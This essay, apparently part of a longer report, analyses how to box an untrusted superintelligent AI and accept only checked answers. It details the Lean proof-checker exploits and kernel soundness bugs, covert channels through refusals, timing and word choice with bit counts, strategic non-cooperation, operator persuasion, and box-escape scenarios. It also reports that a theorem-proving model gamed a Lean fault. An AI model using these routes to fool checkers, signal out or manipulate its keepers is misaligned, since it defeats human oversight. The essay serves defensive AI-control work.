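Lean proofs have misled people many times without any fault in Lean's kernel. One cause is that a Lean file can declare new axioms, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything. A subtler cause is the command native_decide, which accepts the result of running a compiled program. A proof that uses it relies on the entire compiler as well as the kernel, and known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements, according to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). The proofs that the AI company Harmonic announced for problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used this command. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, had to review each use by hand and concluded that they were fine, according to a history that Niels Voss compiled in a discussion begun by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*.

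A file can also change what a statement means. Rute (2025), *A better Lean checker*, gives a short example that redefines addition as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, since 1 × 0 is 0, but the official tools all displayed the familiar plus sign, so a person reading the screen would have thought that Lean had proved something absurd.

Sometimes a complete proof never reaches the kernel. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for proving theorems, were invalid. A Lean command that searches for proofs could fail and still mark the goal as finished without a warning. Nobody had told the model to cheat, but training rewards a model whenever Lean reports success, so a model that triggers a fault like this by chance will learn to use it.

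*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a few nonsensical lines that claim to prove the theorem. The fault was in a basic function that cuts pieces out of text, and a version released in September 2026 fixed it.

### Comparator

Lean's developers built a tool called Comparator to check proofs from untrusted people or AIs. Whoever wants the proof writes a challenge file containing the exact statement, and the untrusted party supplies a solution file. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can change. It then checks that the statement and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that Lean's kernel accepts the proof. The challenge file serves the same purpose as the organisation's own copy of N.

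The tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, also lists what users must still trust, including the sandbox, the kernel, the operating system and the hardware. Users must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because Lean files can run arbitrary programs during compilation, and the solution could have altered the challenge. For the same reason, Voss recommended checking proofs on a separate, trusted machine in extreme cases. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled files, because Lean copies them straight into memory, where a carefully made file could do damage. SafeVerify, a similar tool, works with compiled files, and according to Reservoir, it cannot easily detect some keywords that replace the code a program will run.

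If a challenge leaves part of the answer blank for the solver to fill in, the accepted answer may again not be unique. For example, when the question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a solver can fill the blank with "the Riemann hypothesis" and trivially prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this because the challenge did not require the intended "true" or "false", so Reservoir recommends checking such answers a second time.

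### Bugs in the kernel itself

None of this helps if the kernel is wrong. In May 2025, Mario Carneiro found a soundness bug in it while writing lean4lean, another checker for Lean proofs, and Lean's developers fixed it. People found far more in the summer of 2026, when they began to search with AI.

Patrick Hulin found one such bug with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A harmful program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. Comparator runs the program and the kernel in separate processes, so the bug did not affect it, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026).

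On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The "disproof" exploited a gap in how Lean's kernel checked a complicated kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a false statement and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour, according to the official account excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

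Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list several more repairs in August, including a fix for another soundness bug that affected Comparator. In September the developers fixed three more routes to a false proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models. One arose because the kernel's stored results made some later answers depend on the order of earlier queries. Another was a missing check on a term's type. The third was a 32-bit counter, outside the kernel's logic, that could overflow on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

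The developers fixed the bugs and added checks that should block similar ones. They also limited each whole number the kernel will compute to 128 megabytes, a million times the length of the one number the receiver has to read.

Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges. A kernel is small compared with the software around it, but it still has to handle a rich language of definitions, and a superintelligence would be much more capable than the models that found these bugs.

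### Second checkers and verified checkers

When a kernel may be wrong, *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) suggests checking the proof again with an independent program, proving the kernel correct in another theory, or keeping the kernel small enough for people to check.

Comparator can run a second checker called nanoda, written in a different programming language, and accept only proofs that pass both. According to Lean's 2026 presentation on the subject, disagreements between checkers expose bugs that neither would reveal alone.

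This works well against accidental errors, because two programs seldom make the same mistake on the same input, but it is weaker against an adversary. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), Kumar's "disproof" exploited a bug in Lean that Nanoda did not have and a different bug in Nanoda. One of the September bugs was present in both programs. A superintelligence that could find a fault in each of two complicated checkers could presumably put both attacks in the same file.

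Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for proof checkers, had 36 entries in late November 2026. Some were variants of the same checker, and they were written in languages as varied as Rust, COBOL and x86 assembly. The official checker and 14 others rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test suite. The rest accepted or failed to process at least one. The suite is a useful test, but it contains only known invalid proofs, and a hostile AI would send a new one.

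A formally verified checker comes with a mathematical proof that its code does what it should. Carneiro intends lean4lean to become one for Lean, and the effort has already exposed a bug. Someone still has to check the proof about the checker, but can use a different, simpler system to do so.

The organisation could use this approach for the receiver. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translated working cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and used AI systems to prove it correct. They wrote in May, two months before Kumar's file, that AI output could not compromise soundness because Lean's kernel checks every proof. This is true only if the kernel is correct. The proof also covers only the translated code, so it does not rule out mistakes in the translator or in the compiler that builds the working program.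 For a page of arithmetic, such a proof would usefully supplement careful reading, but the software needed to check it is far larger than the receiver.

### Thompson's compiler

Reading the source code carefully also has a limit, because the computer runs what the compiler produces from it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

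Programmers commonly write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version builds the next. Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this, so the compiler also recognises its own source and adds the same alterations to the next version. Its author can then remove every trace from the source, and each new compiler built from it will still insert the back door. Thompson concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code can protect people from untrusted code.

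David Wheeler later developed a remedy called diverse double-compiling. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to avoid detection.

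The receiver is short enough for engineers to check more directly, by compiling it with several compilers and comparing the machine instructions with the source by hand. Thompson's attack also requires the adversary to tamper with the compiler before anyone uses it to build the checker. AI systems now write a lot of software, so the organisation should prefer a compiler and a processor that are older than the AI. This AI cannot have planted bugs in them, although they may have ordinary ones.

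### Whether any hardware is safe

The commenter who questioned Halberstadt's assumption of perfect security also argued that no hardware is safe from an agent with better ideas than the cleverest hacker. An attack called Rowhammer makes this hard to dismiss. In 2014, researchers showed that a program could change data it had no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby rows of a memory chip. The attack worked without any mistake in the software, because the memory cells were packed so closely that they disturbed one another. A superintelligence may know of other physical effects that people have not discovered.

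But an AI that sends the receiver a number cannot run a program on the receiver. Rowhammer requires a huge number of memory accesses within a fraction of a second, whereas the receiver reads 128 bytes and does a fixed calculation. The receiver's programmers can make it run the same instructions in the same order whatever the bytes are, so that the AI controls only the values in the calculation. The AI also cannot choose the digits of p. To attack the receiver with a string it designed, the AI has to send a wrong answer, and the attack has to work before the receiver rejects that answer.

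The organisation can make this harder by adding a second receiver that uses a different kind of processor after the first. Even if the AI took over the first receiver, it could send only 128 bytes to the second, and would have to fit another successful attack into them.

Even a short input can be harmful. Dozens of machine instructions fit in 128 bytes, and several checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena wrongly accepted invalid proofs of less than two kilobytes. Those checkers interpret their input as definitions and rules, so a few bytes can greatly affect what they do next, whereas the receiver only does arithmetic on its input.

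The fibre may not be the only physical connection. Computers affect each other through shared power supplies, radio emissions and heat, so the receiver needs its own power supply, shielding and some distance from the AI. Even if engineers block every route they know about, they cannot prove that no others exist.

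## What an AI can signal by refusing, delaying or choosing what to answer

Even if the fibre to the receiver is the AI's only connection to the outside world, the AI can decide whether to send p, and when. If the organisation asks for many keys, the AI can also decide which ones to send. It can encode a message in any of these decisions, though not in the digits of a key.

### The confinement problem

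Computer scientists first studied this difficulty in ordinary programs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is to ensure that the program returns its results to the customer without passing the data to the program's owner.

A program that is blocked from writing files and sending messages can still leak data. Its owner has to see a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount it charges. It can also switch between heavy and light use of the computer, so that another program on the same machine notices the changes in speed. Lampson called this second kind of route, which was not meant to carry information, a covert channel.

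His remedy, masking, is to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels. For example, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the owner can only accept or reject it. A customer who finds masking too expensive can instead limit how much information gets through.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the confinement problem to AI. With the lost key, the organisation worries less about leaked secrets than about the AI influencing events outside its box. The AI cannot choose the content of a correct answer, because N determines every digit of p. The organisation can also hide when the AI answered by releasing the answer at a fixed time. But it cannot hide a refusal, because it cannot force the AI to send p. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for AI agents, uses the term "presence channel" for information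 conveyed by whether an agent acts at all.

### Counting the possible messages

A channel's capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably send information through it. If the set of questions is fixed and the channel has no errors, the total information the AI can send is its free choice, measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes it can cause.

Suppose the organisation asks for 1,000 keys and the AI can find them all. The AI can answer or refuse each request, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, or 1,000 bits. If the organisation allows at most ten refusals, the number of patterns is

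C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, 10),

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 1,000. The sum is about 2.7 × 10²³, and its base-2 logarithm is about 78.

The timing of an answer can carry more information than a refusal. An AI that can choose the millisecond at which it gives a single answer within a ten-minute window can send about 19 bits, because the window contains 600,000 milliseconds. If the observer's clock is accurate to a microsecond, the AI can send about 29 bits. Zhang, Askarov and Myers note in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an action can in principle encode unlimited information.

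| What the AI can choose | Possible outcomes | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 keys to refuse, without limit | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| Which of 1,000 keys to refuse, up to ten | about 2.7 × 10²³ | about 78 bits |
| The millisecond within ten minutes at which one answer appears | 600,000 | about 19 bits |
| Whether 1,000 keys appear together at a fixed time, or none do | 2 | 1 bit |

### Fixed release times

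In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano's filter accepts an answer only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result at exactly ten minutes. People outside therefore can't tell whether the AI finished after one minute or nine.

This delays every answer until the deadline, and it loses any answer that would have taken eleven minutes. A longer deadline loses fewer answers but delays all of them further. The organisation has been without its archive for years, so it could easily set a deadline of a week.

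Computers do not meet such deadlines exactly. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems* tested two ways of holding back a program's results until fixed times, one in the application and one inside the operating system. Both released results slightly late and by varying amounts, so an observer could distinguish many more timings. If a result could appear at any of eight distinguishable moments, and the AI could influence which, it could again send three bits. The receiver should therefore have its own clock and release the result without involving any hardware that the AI uses.

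Many systems cannot make their users wait until a single deadline. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes how to delay each output so that the timing reveals no more than a chosen number of bits. A lower limit makes the system slower. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (Wu and Ford, 2015) describes a system that paces the outputs of cloud computers and gives the programs running on them an artificial clock. An AI that cannot tell the real time would find it harder to signal through timing.

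### Batches and random losses

The organisation can limit the AI to signalling one bit across 1,000 requests by holding every key in the receiver until the deadline and releasing them only if all 1,000 pass. But a single failure then blocks every key. If each key has a 1% chance of being too hard for the AI, the chance of getting all 1,000 is about one in 23,000. Ten separate batches of 100 would each succeed about 37% of the time, but they would let the AI signal ten bits.

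Another approach is to hide refusals among random failures. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) analyses a database in which every user must approve a change. A user with access to secrets can send a 1 to the person requesting the change by voting against it, and a 0 by voting for it. Other users sometimes vote against changes, so some 0s arrive as 1s. The system can add random votes against changes so that more 0s arrive as 1s.

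By their formulas, if there are 15 users and each of the 13 bystanders votes against a change 10% of the time, capacity falls from one bit per vote to about 0.15. But if all 15 users vote this way, an ordinary change needs almost five attempts on average.

If the organisation threw away half of the AI's correct keys at random, the most information the AI could send through 1,000 requests would fall from 1,000 bits to about 320. The organisation would lose 500 keys, and the AI could still send about four times as much information as it could under a limit of ten refusals.

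### A cap on refusals

In *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, Halberstadt limits a theorem-proving oracle to refusing 1% of questions, or ten in 1,000. He thought this would leave the AI "very little slack". The limit reduces what the AI can signal from 1,000 bits to 78, but 78 bits are enough for nine characters of ordinary text, or about 50 letters of perfectly compressed English. Most of this information comes from which requests the AI refuses. Even a limit of one refusal would leave about ten bits, because the AI could use it to point to any of the 1,000 requests.

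The total also depends on when the organisation releases the keys. If it releases each key as it arrives, and the AI does not mind being shut down, the AI can choose when to make its eleventh refusal, which raises the total to about 84 bits. If the organisation instead holds all the keys until the end and destroys them if the AI exceeds the limit, exceeding it adds only one outcome and the total stays at 78 bits.

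A strict limit on refusals can also shut down an honest AI. If the limit is ten in 1,000 keys, an honest AI that fails on 1% of keys through lack of ability has about a 42% chance of exceeding it, and one that fails on 2% has about a 99% chance. A hostile AI that can find every key never fails by accident, so it can choose which ten keys to refuse.

Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. The organisation could likewise restore the AI to the same saved state before each request, so that it could not count its refusals or track how much of a message it had sent. This would make a long message harder to send, but critics of Christiano's extraction scheme argued that separate copies might still coordinate without contact.

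### Refusals that change the next question

These calculations assume that the organisation has already decided what to ask. Suppose instead that it has 16 archives, each with its own key and each containing a copy of a contract it needs. It asks the AI for one key at a time and stops as soon as an archive opens. If the AI refuses to supply the first ten keys and then supplies the eleventh, staff open only the eleventh archive. Each key has only one correct value, but the AI still chooses among 17 outcomes (one of the 16 archives opens, or none does), which lets it signal about four bits.

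The danger is greater when people choose their next question after seeing the AI fail to answer the last one. For example, suppose a laboratory asks for a proof that a design meets its specification. The AI has a proof but withholds it, so the engineers change the design and ask again. After several rounds, they may arrive at the design the AI wanted them to build, with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

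The 2022 post that proposed using interactive proofs with an untrusted AI calls this strategic non-cooperation and describes it as a potentially fatal obstacle to the approach. A better checker would not help, because the AI has not sent anything false. Refusals still convey few bits, at most one per question, but a superintelligence that predicts people well may know what each refusal will lead them to do.

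The post suggests that people commit beforehand to a plan that sets which question follows each result. The AI then cannot exploit their improvisation, but they must be willing to accept every route through the plan. Twenty questions with two possible results each can end in about a million ways, and an AI that can answer every question can choose any of those endings. The author also worries that people may be unable to write a useful plan in advance, particularly for a large project whose later steps depend on what the earlier ones reveal.

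A fixed list is simpler, because the questions do not depend on the AI's answers. The organisation could choose one of its 16 archives by tossing a coin four times, ask only for that key and give up if the AI does not supply it. By refusing, the AI could keep the contract from the organisation, but it could not choose which archive staff open. Giving up is the difficult part, but if staff toss the coins again after each failure, the AI can refuse until they reach the archive it prefers.

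### Why refusal looks like inability

If the AI gives no answer, it may have no solution or it may be hiding one, as in Christiano's extraction scheme. The organisation knows that N has factors, but it has no proof of whether a particular AI can find them.

The difference matters because, as Christiano pointed out in the comments on his post, an AI without a solution cannot influence the result, since nothing it sends will make the filter return success.

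People could compare several AIs on problems of different difficulty, as the 2022 post also suggests. If a weaker system solves a problem that a stronger one does not, the stronger one may be holding back. But people often cannot judge how difficult an unsolved problem is, and every AI they try might refuse.

The organisation can run a better test with keys, because it can make as many as it likes. It could generate 99 new keys with the same software that made N, record their factors, and send all 100 numbers to the AI in random order. An AI trying to withhold only the factors of N must work out which number is N. If it guesses at random, it will be right 1% of the time. So if the AI factors every test key and fails only on N, the organisation has good reason to suspect that it recognised N.

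The AI may easily recognise N, though, because organisations often publish their public keys and N may have appeared in its training data. The test also cannot expose an AI that refuses all 100 requests, because an AI with no factoring method would do the same.

### Who receives the signal

The most likely receiver of such a signal is a staff member trying to understand a failure. That person might decide that the AI needs a faster computer, more background information or access to another machine. A hostile AI may want all three and could get them by refusing to answer. The organisation should therefore decide beforehand not to respond to any failure by giving the AI more resources or access.

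A later AI might also read the records of which requests failed, or learn from them during training. Christiano worried that an AI might accept punishment if its refusal would help a future AI escape and that future AI would reward it. To give that reward, the future AI would have to know what the first one wanted. Destroying all information about the first AI's goals would prevent the reward, but the only methods Christiano could think of required a quantum computer, and he considered them impractical unless advanced AI was a very long way off. Deleting the record of failed requests is much easier and would hide the pattern of refusals from a later AI, unless staff had written about it elsewhere.

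The receiver could also be an accomplice outside the organisation, who agreed on a code with the AI before it went into the box. The accomplice might learn only which old archives are open again, but that could be enough to convey a message. If there are 1,000 archives and the AI may refuse ten keys, its choice of which keys to refuse could encode a random password of 11 characters. Keeping the results secret would block this channel, at least until the organisation begins to use its records in public.

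### When a few bits matter

A channel with low capacity can still be unsafe. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel in which the first bit takes one unit of time to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the channel's capacity is zero. Yet a sender can deliver four bits without error in 15 units of time.

They propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity, based on how long a short message is, how accurately it arrives and how much time it takes. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak is enough to compromise and systems that are in danger only if information escapes continuously at a high rate. A computer that stores one password is an example of the first kind, and a collection of thousands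 of films is an example of the second.

Small leaks are more dangerous when the sender is intelligent, because it can choose what to leak. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting the number of leaked bits may therefore not limit the harm. In Lampson's example, an ordinary faulty program might leak a random piece of the customer's file, but a strategic one would leak the most damaging fact, such as whether she is likely to default on a loan. The program and its owner may not need to agree on a code beforehand if both can work out which fact is most damaging.

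According to Schroeder de Witt, limiting capacity protects against harm only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge to settle on the same harmful fact, or the channel carries too little information to convey that fact. The organisation assumes that its AI is strategic, so it cannot rely on the first condition. It can make the second more likely to hold by restricting who sees the results. The third fails whenever the harmful fact is the answer to a yes-or-no question, because even a single all-or-nothing batch lets the AI send one bit.

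One bit is too short to contain an argument or a plan, but it can trigger something people or machines have already prepared. If the arrival of p only starts the program that decrypts the archive, the AI is choosing between two outcomes the organisation has considered. The choice is worth much more to the AI if the organisation has also promised it an internet connection if it succeeds.

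## Why nobody should have to read what the AI writes

Once the archive is open, staff may want to know how the AI found p and ask it for a page of explanation. This gives the AI far more freedom than asking for the key did, though it may seem a smaller request. Suppose the explanation has 20 sentences and the AI can word each one in eight ways without changing its meaning. There are then 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, equally true versions. Choosing among them gives the AI 60 bits of free choice, compared with one bit when it supplied p, and it can also choose what to include and what to leave out.

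No simple program can pick out the harmless versions of an explanation, because nobody can define a good explanation precisely enough. A person has to read the text and judge it, which exposes them to it before they know whether it is safe. The receiver that divides N by p works the same way after the division as before, but a reader may come away with a new belief, a new worry or an idea for the next question.

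### A valid proof with a threat in it

Even a mathematical proof could manipulate its reader, even though fixed rules settle whether it is valid. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano's genie could hide its threat in a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

A proof written for people has many parts that do not affect its validity, such as the names of intermediate results, worked examples and remarks about what else the method might do. For example, an AI could truthfully remark that the same method breaks a cipher the reader's bank uses, and offer to explain the repair if it had a faster computer.

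When many texts are acceptable, the AI can also search for the most effective one. As *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out, an AI can draft many replies and send only the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. If the persuasiveness of a text's true versions follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is about 4.9 above.

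Yudkowsky considers the human operators a weak point in any box. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, because people understand the game completely. But nobody understands the human mind nearly as well, and it is open to illusions and hypnosis. He compares the operators to a person in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner but can't tell why the air comes out cold. An operator could likewise watch a manipulation happen without understanding why it works. Yudkowsky concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak AIs. This is a strong argument against a box whose operators read the AI's words, but a much weaker one if no words reach them.

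### How far text can move people

Experiments on persuasion give some idea of what existing AIs can do with words alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

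Randomly chosen members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, raised it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research on topics they had picked themselves. The AIs raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

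In the fourth experiment, people who had talked to an AI gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by about 7 pence.

The AIs' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produced. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AIs to human length and speed, the AIs lost their lead over specially coached debaters but still matched the best human persuaders in the study. A limit on length therefore weakens this kind of influence without removing it.

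The participants were also bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AIs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This decline matters a great deal for election campaigns, but it is less comforting for the organisation, because an AI trying to get one decision from one operator needs the effect to last only until the operator acts.

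The experiments do not show how much an AI could do with text whose content is more tightly constrained. The AIs had to argue for a particular proposal, but they could make any claims, true or false, and answer objections as they came up. A proof leaves less room because every step must be valid, and its reader is usually an expert who has plenty of time and knows where it came from. Knowing the source may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The experiments also used commercial models, whereas the organisation has to plan for a superintelligence. The case against reading a valid proof therefore depends mainly on how much choice the proof leaves the AI, and only indirectly on these figures.

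### A message from the stars

Astronomers who listen for other civilisations have considered the similar problem of receiving a message from an author who may be far more capable than they are and whose intentions they do not know. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can make a complex message safe with certainty.

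If an alien message is simple enough to print, such as a black-and-white picture, people can study it on paper, and any harm must come from its meaning. A threat to blow up the Sun tomorrow, for example, could cause panic whether or not it was true. Longer messages need a computer, and if the aliens compressed the data, people have to run the aliens' program to decompress it. Even a mathematical proof could carry a virus if it were sent as a TeX file, because TeX, the system mathematicians use to lay out formulas, is a full programming language.

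Hippke and Learned argue that an AI held in quarantine, the usual suggestion, will eventually get out if it has some chance of escape in every period. They imagine a message that contains an AI, which its keepers run on a sealed computer on the Moon with bombs ready to destroy it. The experiment is pointless unless people talk to the AI, but then it can offer them a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. That looks like a fair trade, and the AI can keep trading. It can also offer the cure privately to a guard whose daughter is dying.

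That last step also assumes that the yearly chance doesn't shrink too quickly. A steady chance of 1% a year gives about a 63% chance over a century, but if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The experiment also doesn't have to run for ever, because the organisation with the lost key can ask its question and switch the AI off at the deadline.

Other critics doubted that an alien virus could work at all. A commenter on *Malware from Space* (Schneier, 2018), a security expert's blog post about the paper, objected that nobody can design malware for an operating system without a copy to analyse. Schneier himself thought people were more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs. An earlier comment under Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) argued that a signal that did work as a virus would probably have come from Earth. That commenter took more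 seriously the idea of a Trojan horse, in which the senders describe a computer for people to build and supply code too vast and alien to understand.

Some people defend quarantine. A reader commenting on *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (McConnell, 2021), an essay on messages made of programs, argued that a sealed computer would contain the code and that the real danger was people deliberately evading the precautions. Another of Schneier's readers noted that a message nobody can decontaminate is not necessarily an existential threat. Code on an isolated machine does no harm until information gets out, and that takes human help. But Hippke and Learned's scenario already includes someone who might help, a guard with a sick child. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett, whom Cooper (2026) interviewed for *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, calls the concern legitimate and thinks there would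 probably always be some risk of an outside connection.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) applies Hippke and Learned's warning to superintelligence built on Earth. In that case we can't rely on the objection that the sender would be unfamiliar with our computers, because an AI trained on human writing may know our operating systems, and us, very well.

Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read any message that arrives, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. The organisation cannot reason that way, since it assumes its AI is hostile. But p is as simple as the messages Hippke and Learned would study on paper. Its 308 digits fit on one sheet, so they could do harm only through their meaning, which the AI cannot choose.

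### Nowhere to put a watermark

A text may contain information that its reader cannot see. While at OpenAI, Aaronson devised a way to watermark a language model's writing so that someone with a secret key can show which model produced it. A language model normally picks each word at random from several likely ones. In Aaronson's scheme, a function that depends on the key determines each choice instead. The choices look random to anyone without the key, and the quality of the writing does not change.

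Suppose a model is equally likely to write "big" or "large" in each of ten places, and the key now decides which. An unmarked text has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the key in all ten places, so a full match is good evidence that the model wrote the text. An AI could use the same ten places to send an accomplice ten bits of its own choosing.

The watermark needs entropy, the unpredictability of the model's choices, measured in bits. Each choice between "big" and "large" supplies one bit. A commenter on Aaronson's talk said award speeches all sound the same, which might make it impossible to label the ones an AI wrote. Aaronson replied that when there is no entropy among the high-quality outputs, there is "nowhere to embed a watermark".

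The prime p is an extreme case because only one string passes the check. The AI has no choice of wording in which to hide a message, however ingenious its code.

Rewording offers some protection for ordinary text. Aaronson notes that a student can remove his watermark by asking for a term paper in French and running it through a translation program. The organisation could use a program it trusts to reword whatever the AI writes, which would destroy messages hidden in the choice of words but leave the ideas intact. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, and a faithful translation keeps every claim, so the reworded text could still be persuasive. Researchers are looking for ways to put watermarks in the ideas themselves, where they would survive translation. If they succeed, a hostile AI could presumably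 hide messages there too.

### Proofs that people do not read

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Nobody has suggested that the manuscripts contain threats, but they show what people would gain and lose by accepting mathematics without reading it. About 42% of the main results had a computer-checkable proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). People have to check the other results by reading the arguments. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen more.

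Machine-checked proofs greatly reduce how much people have to read. For ten earlier results that OpenAI released in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that anyone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. With an untrusted AI, people should write those statements themselves, as they do for Comparator. A program can then check each proof, delete it, and turn on a green lamp if it is valid.

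This leaves the AI one bit of free choice per problem, as Halberstadt's theorem-proving oracle does, provided the checker has no bugs like those in Lean's kernel. For a fixed list of 4,000 problems, the AI gets at most 4,000 bits, fewer than it would get from a few pages of prose.

Sometimes people mostly want a verdict. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and computer scientists have proved many other results by assuming it. A green lamp would give them good reason to accept all those results, even if nobody had seen the proof.

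More often, mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. A proof may introduce a method that solves other problems, but the lamp shows nothing about the method or about whether the result is new or important. OpenAI consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members hold that machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding, as Exame reports in *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026). OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences where people can study the results. If a hostile superintelligence had written the proofs, many experts would spend months absorbing its ideas.

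As a partial remedy, a program can delete the comments from a formal proof and replace every name with a number before anyone reads it. This removes the easiest hiding places, but the AI still chose the intermediate results and their order, and a reader who wants to understand the proof has to follow its reasoning. A more cautious community could publish only the verdict and leave mathematicians to find their own proof. That might take decades, but they would know from the start that a proof exists.

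## Correct answers that still serve the AI's aims

An organisation that never reads the AI's words still acts on its answers, and a superintelligence may foresee those actions. If they help the AI, it has no reason to lie. It can also gain by choosing which true answers to give or, when many answers would pass the check, by picking the one that helps it most.

### Three keys, each with one right answer

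Suppose three people each give the AI a 2,048-bit number and ask for its smaller prime factor. The first works for an organisation that has lost the key to its own archive. The second works for a government that has intercepted a rival state's messages. The third wants the private key that a software supplier uses to sign its updates. The same checker accepts exactly one string for each number, but the answers can do very different amounts of harm.

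Opening the archive can be a bounded use, meaning that people decided on it in advance and understand its effects. It affects nobody outside the organisation unless the records themselves are dangerous.

The government can also decide in advance to read the messages, but it can't know what effects this will have, because they depend on what the messages say. A minister who reads about troop movements might order a strike. The rival might notice that someone has broken its cipher and react. The government could limit how it uses the messages by having a program search them for one ship's name and report only its next port, but it would lose most of the intelligence it wanted.

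The signing key is the most dangerous of the three. Computers install an update if it carries the supplier's signature, so anyone with the key can make them install anything. In 2012 researchers found that malware called Flame had spread between Windows computers using a forged Microsoft signature. A stolen signing key keeps working until the supplier replaces it on every machine, and nobody can list in advance everything its holder might do.

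Even a signing key can have a limited use, though. Suppose the supplier has lost the only key its devices accept for signing updates. Its engineers could write and review a single update that installs a new public key, sign it on an isolated computer with the recovered key, and then erase the recovered key. The AI would still know the old key and could pass it to an accomplice if it escaped, so devices that miss the update would remain at risk.

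| Key | What the holder can do | Can the use be bounded? |
|---|---|---|
| To one's own archive | read old records | yes, if staff also control who opens the files |
| To a rival state's messages | learn secrets and act on them | only for a narrow search fixed in advance |
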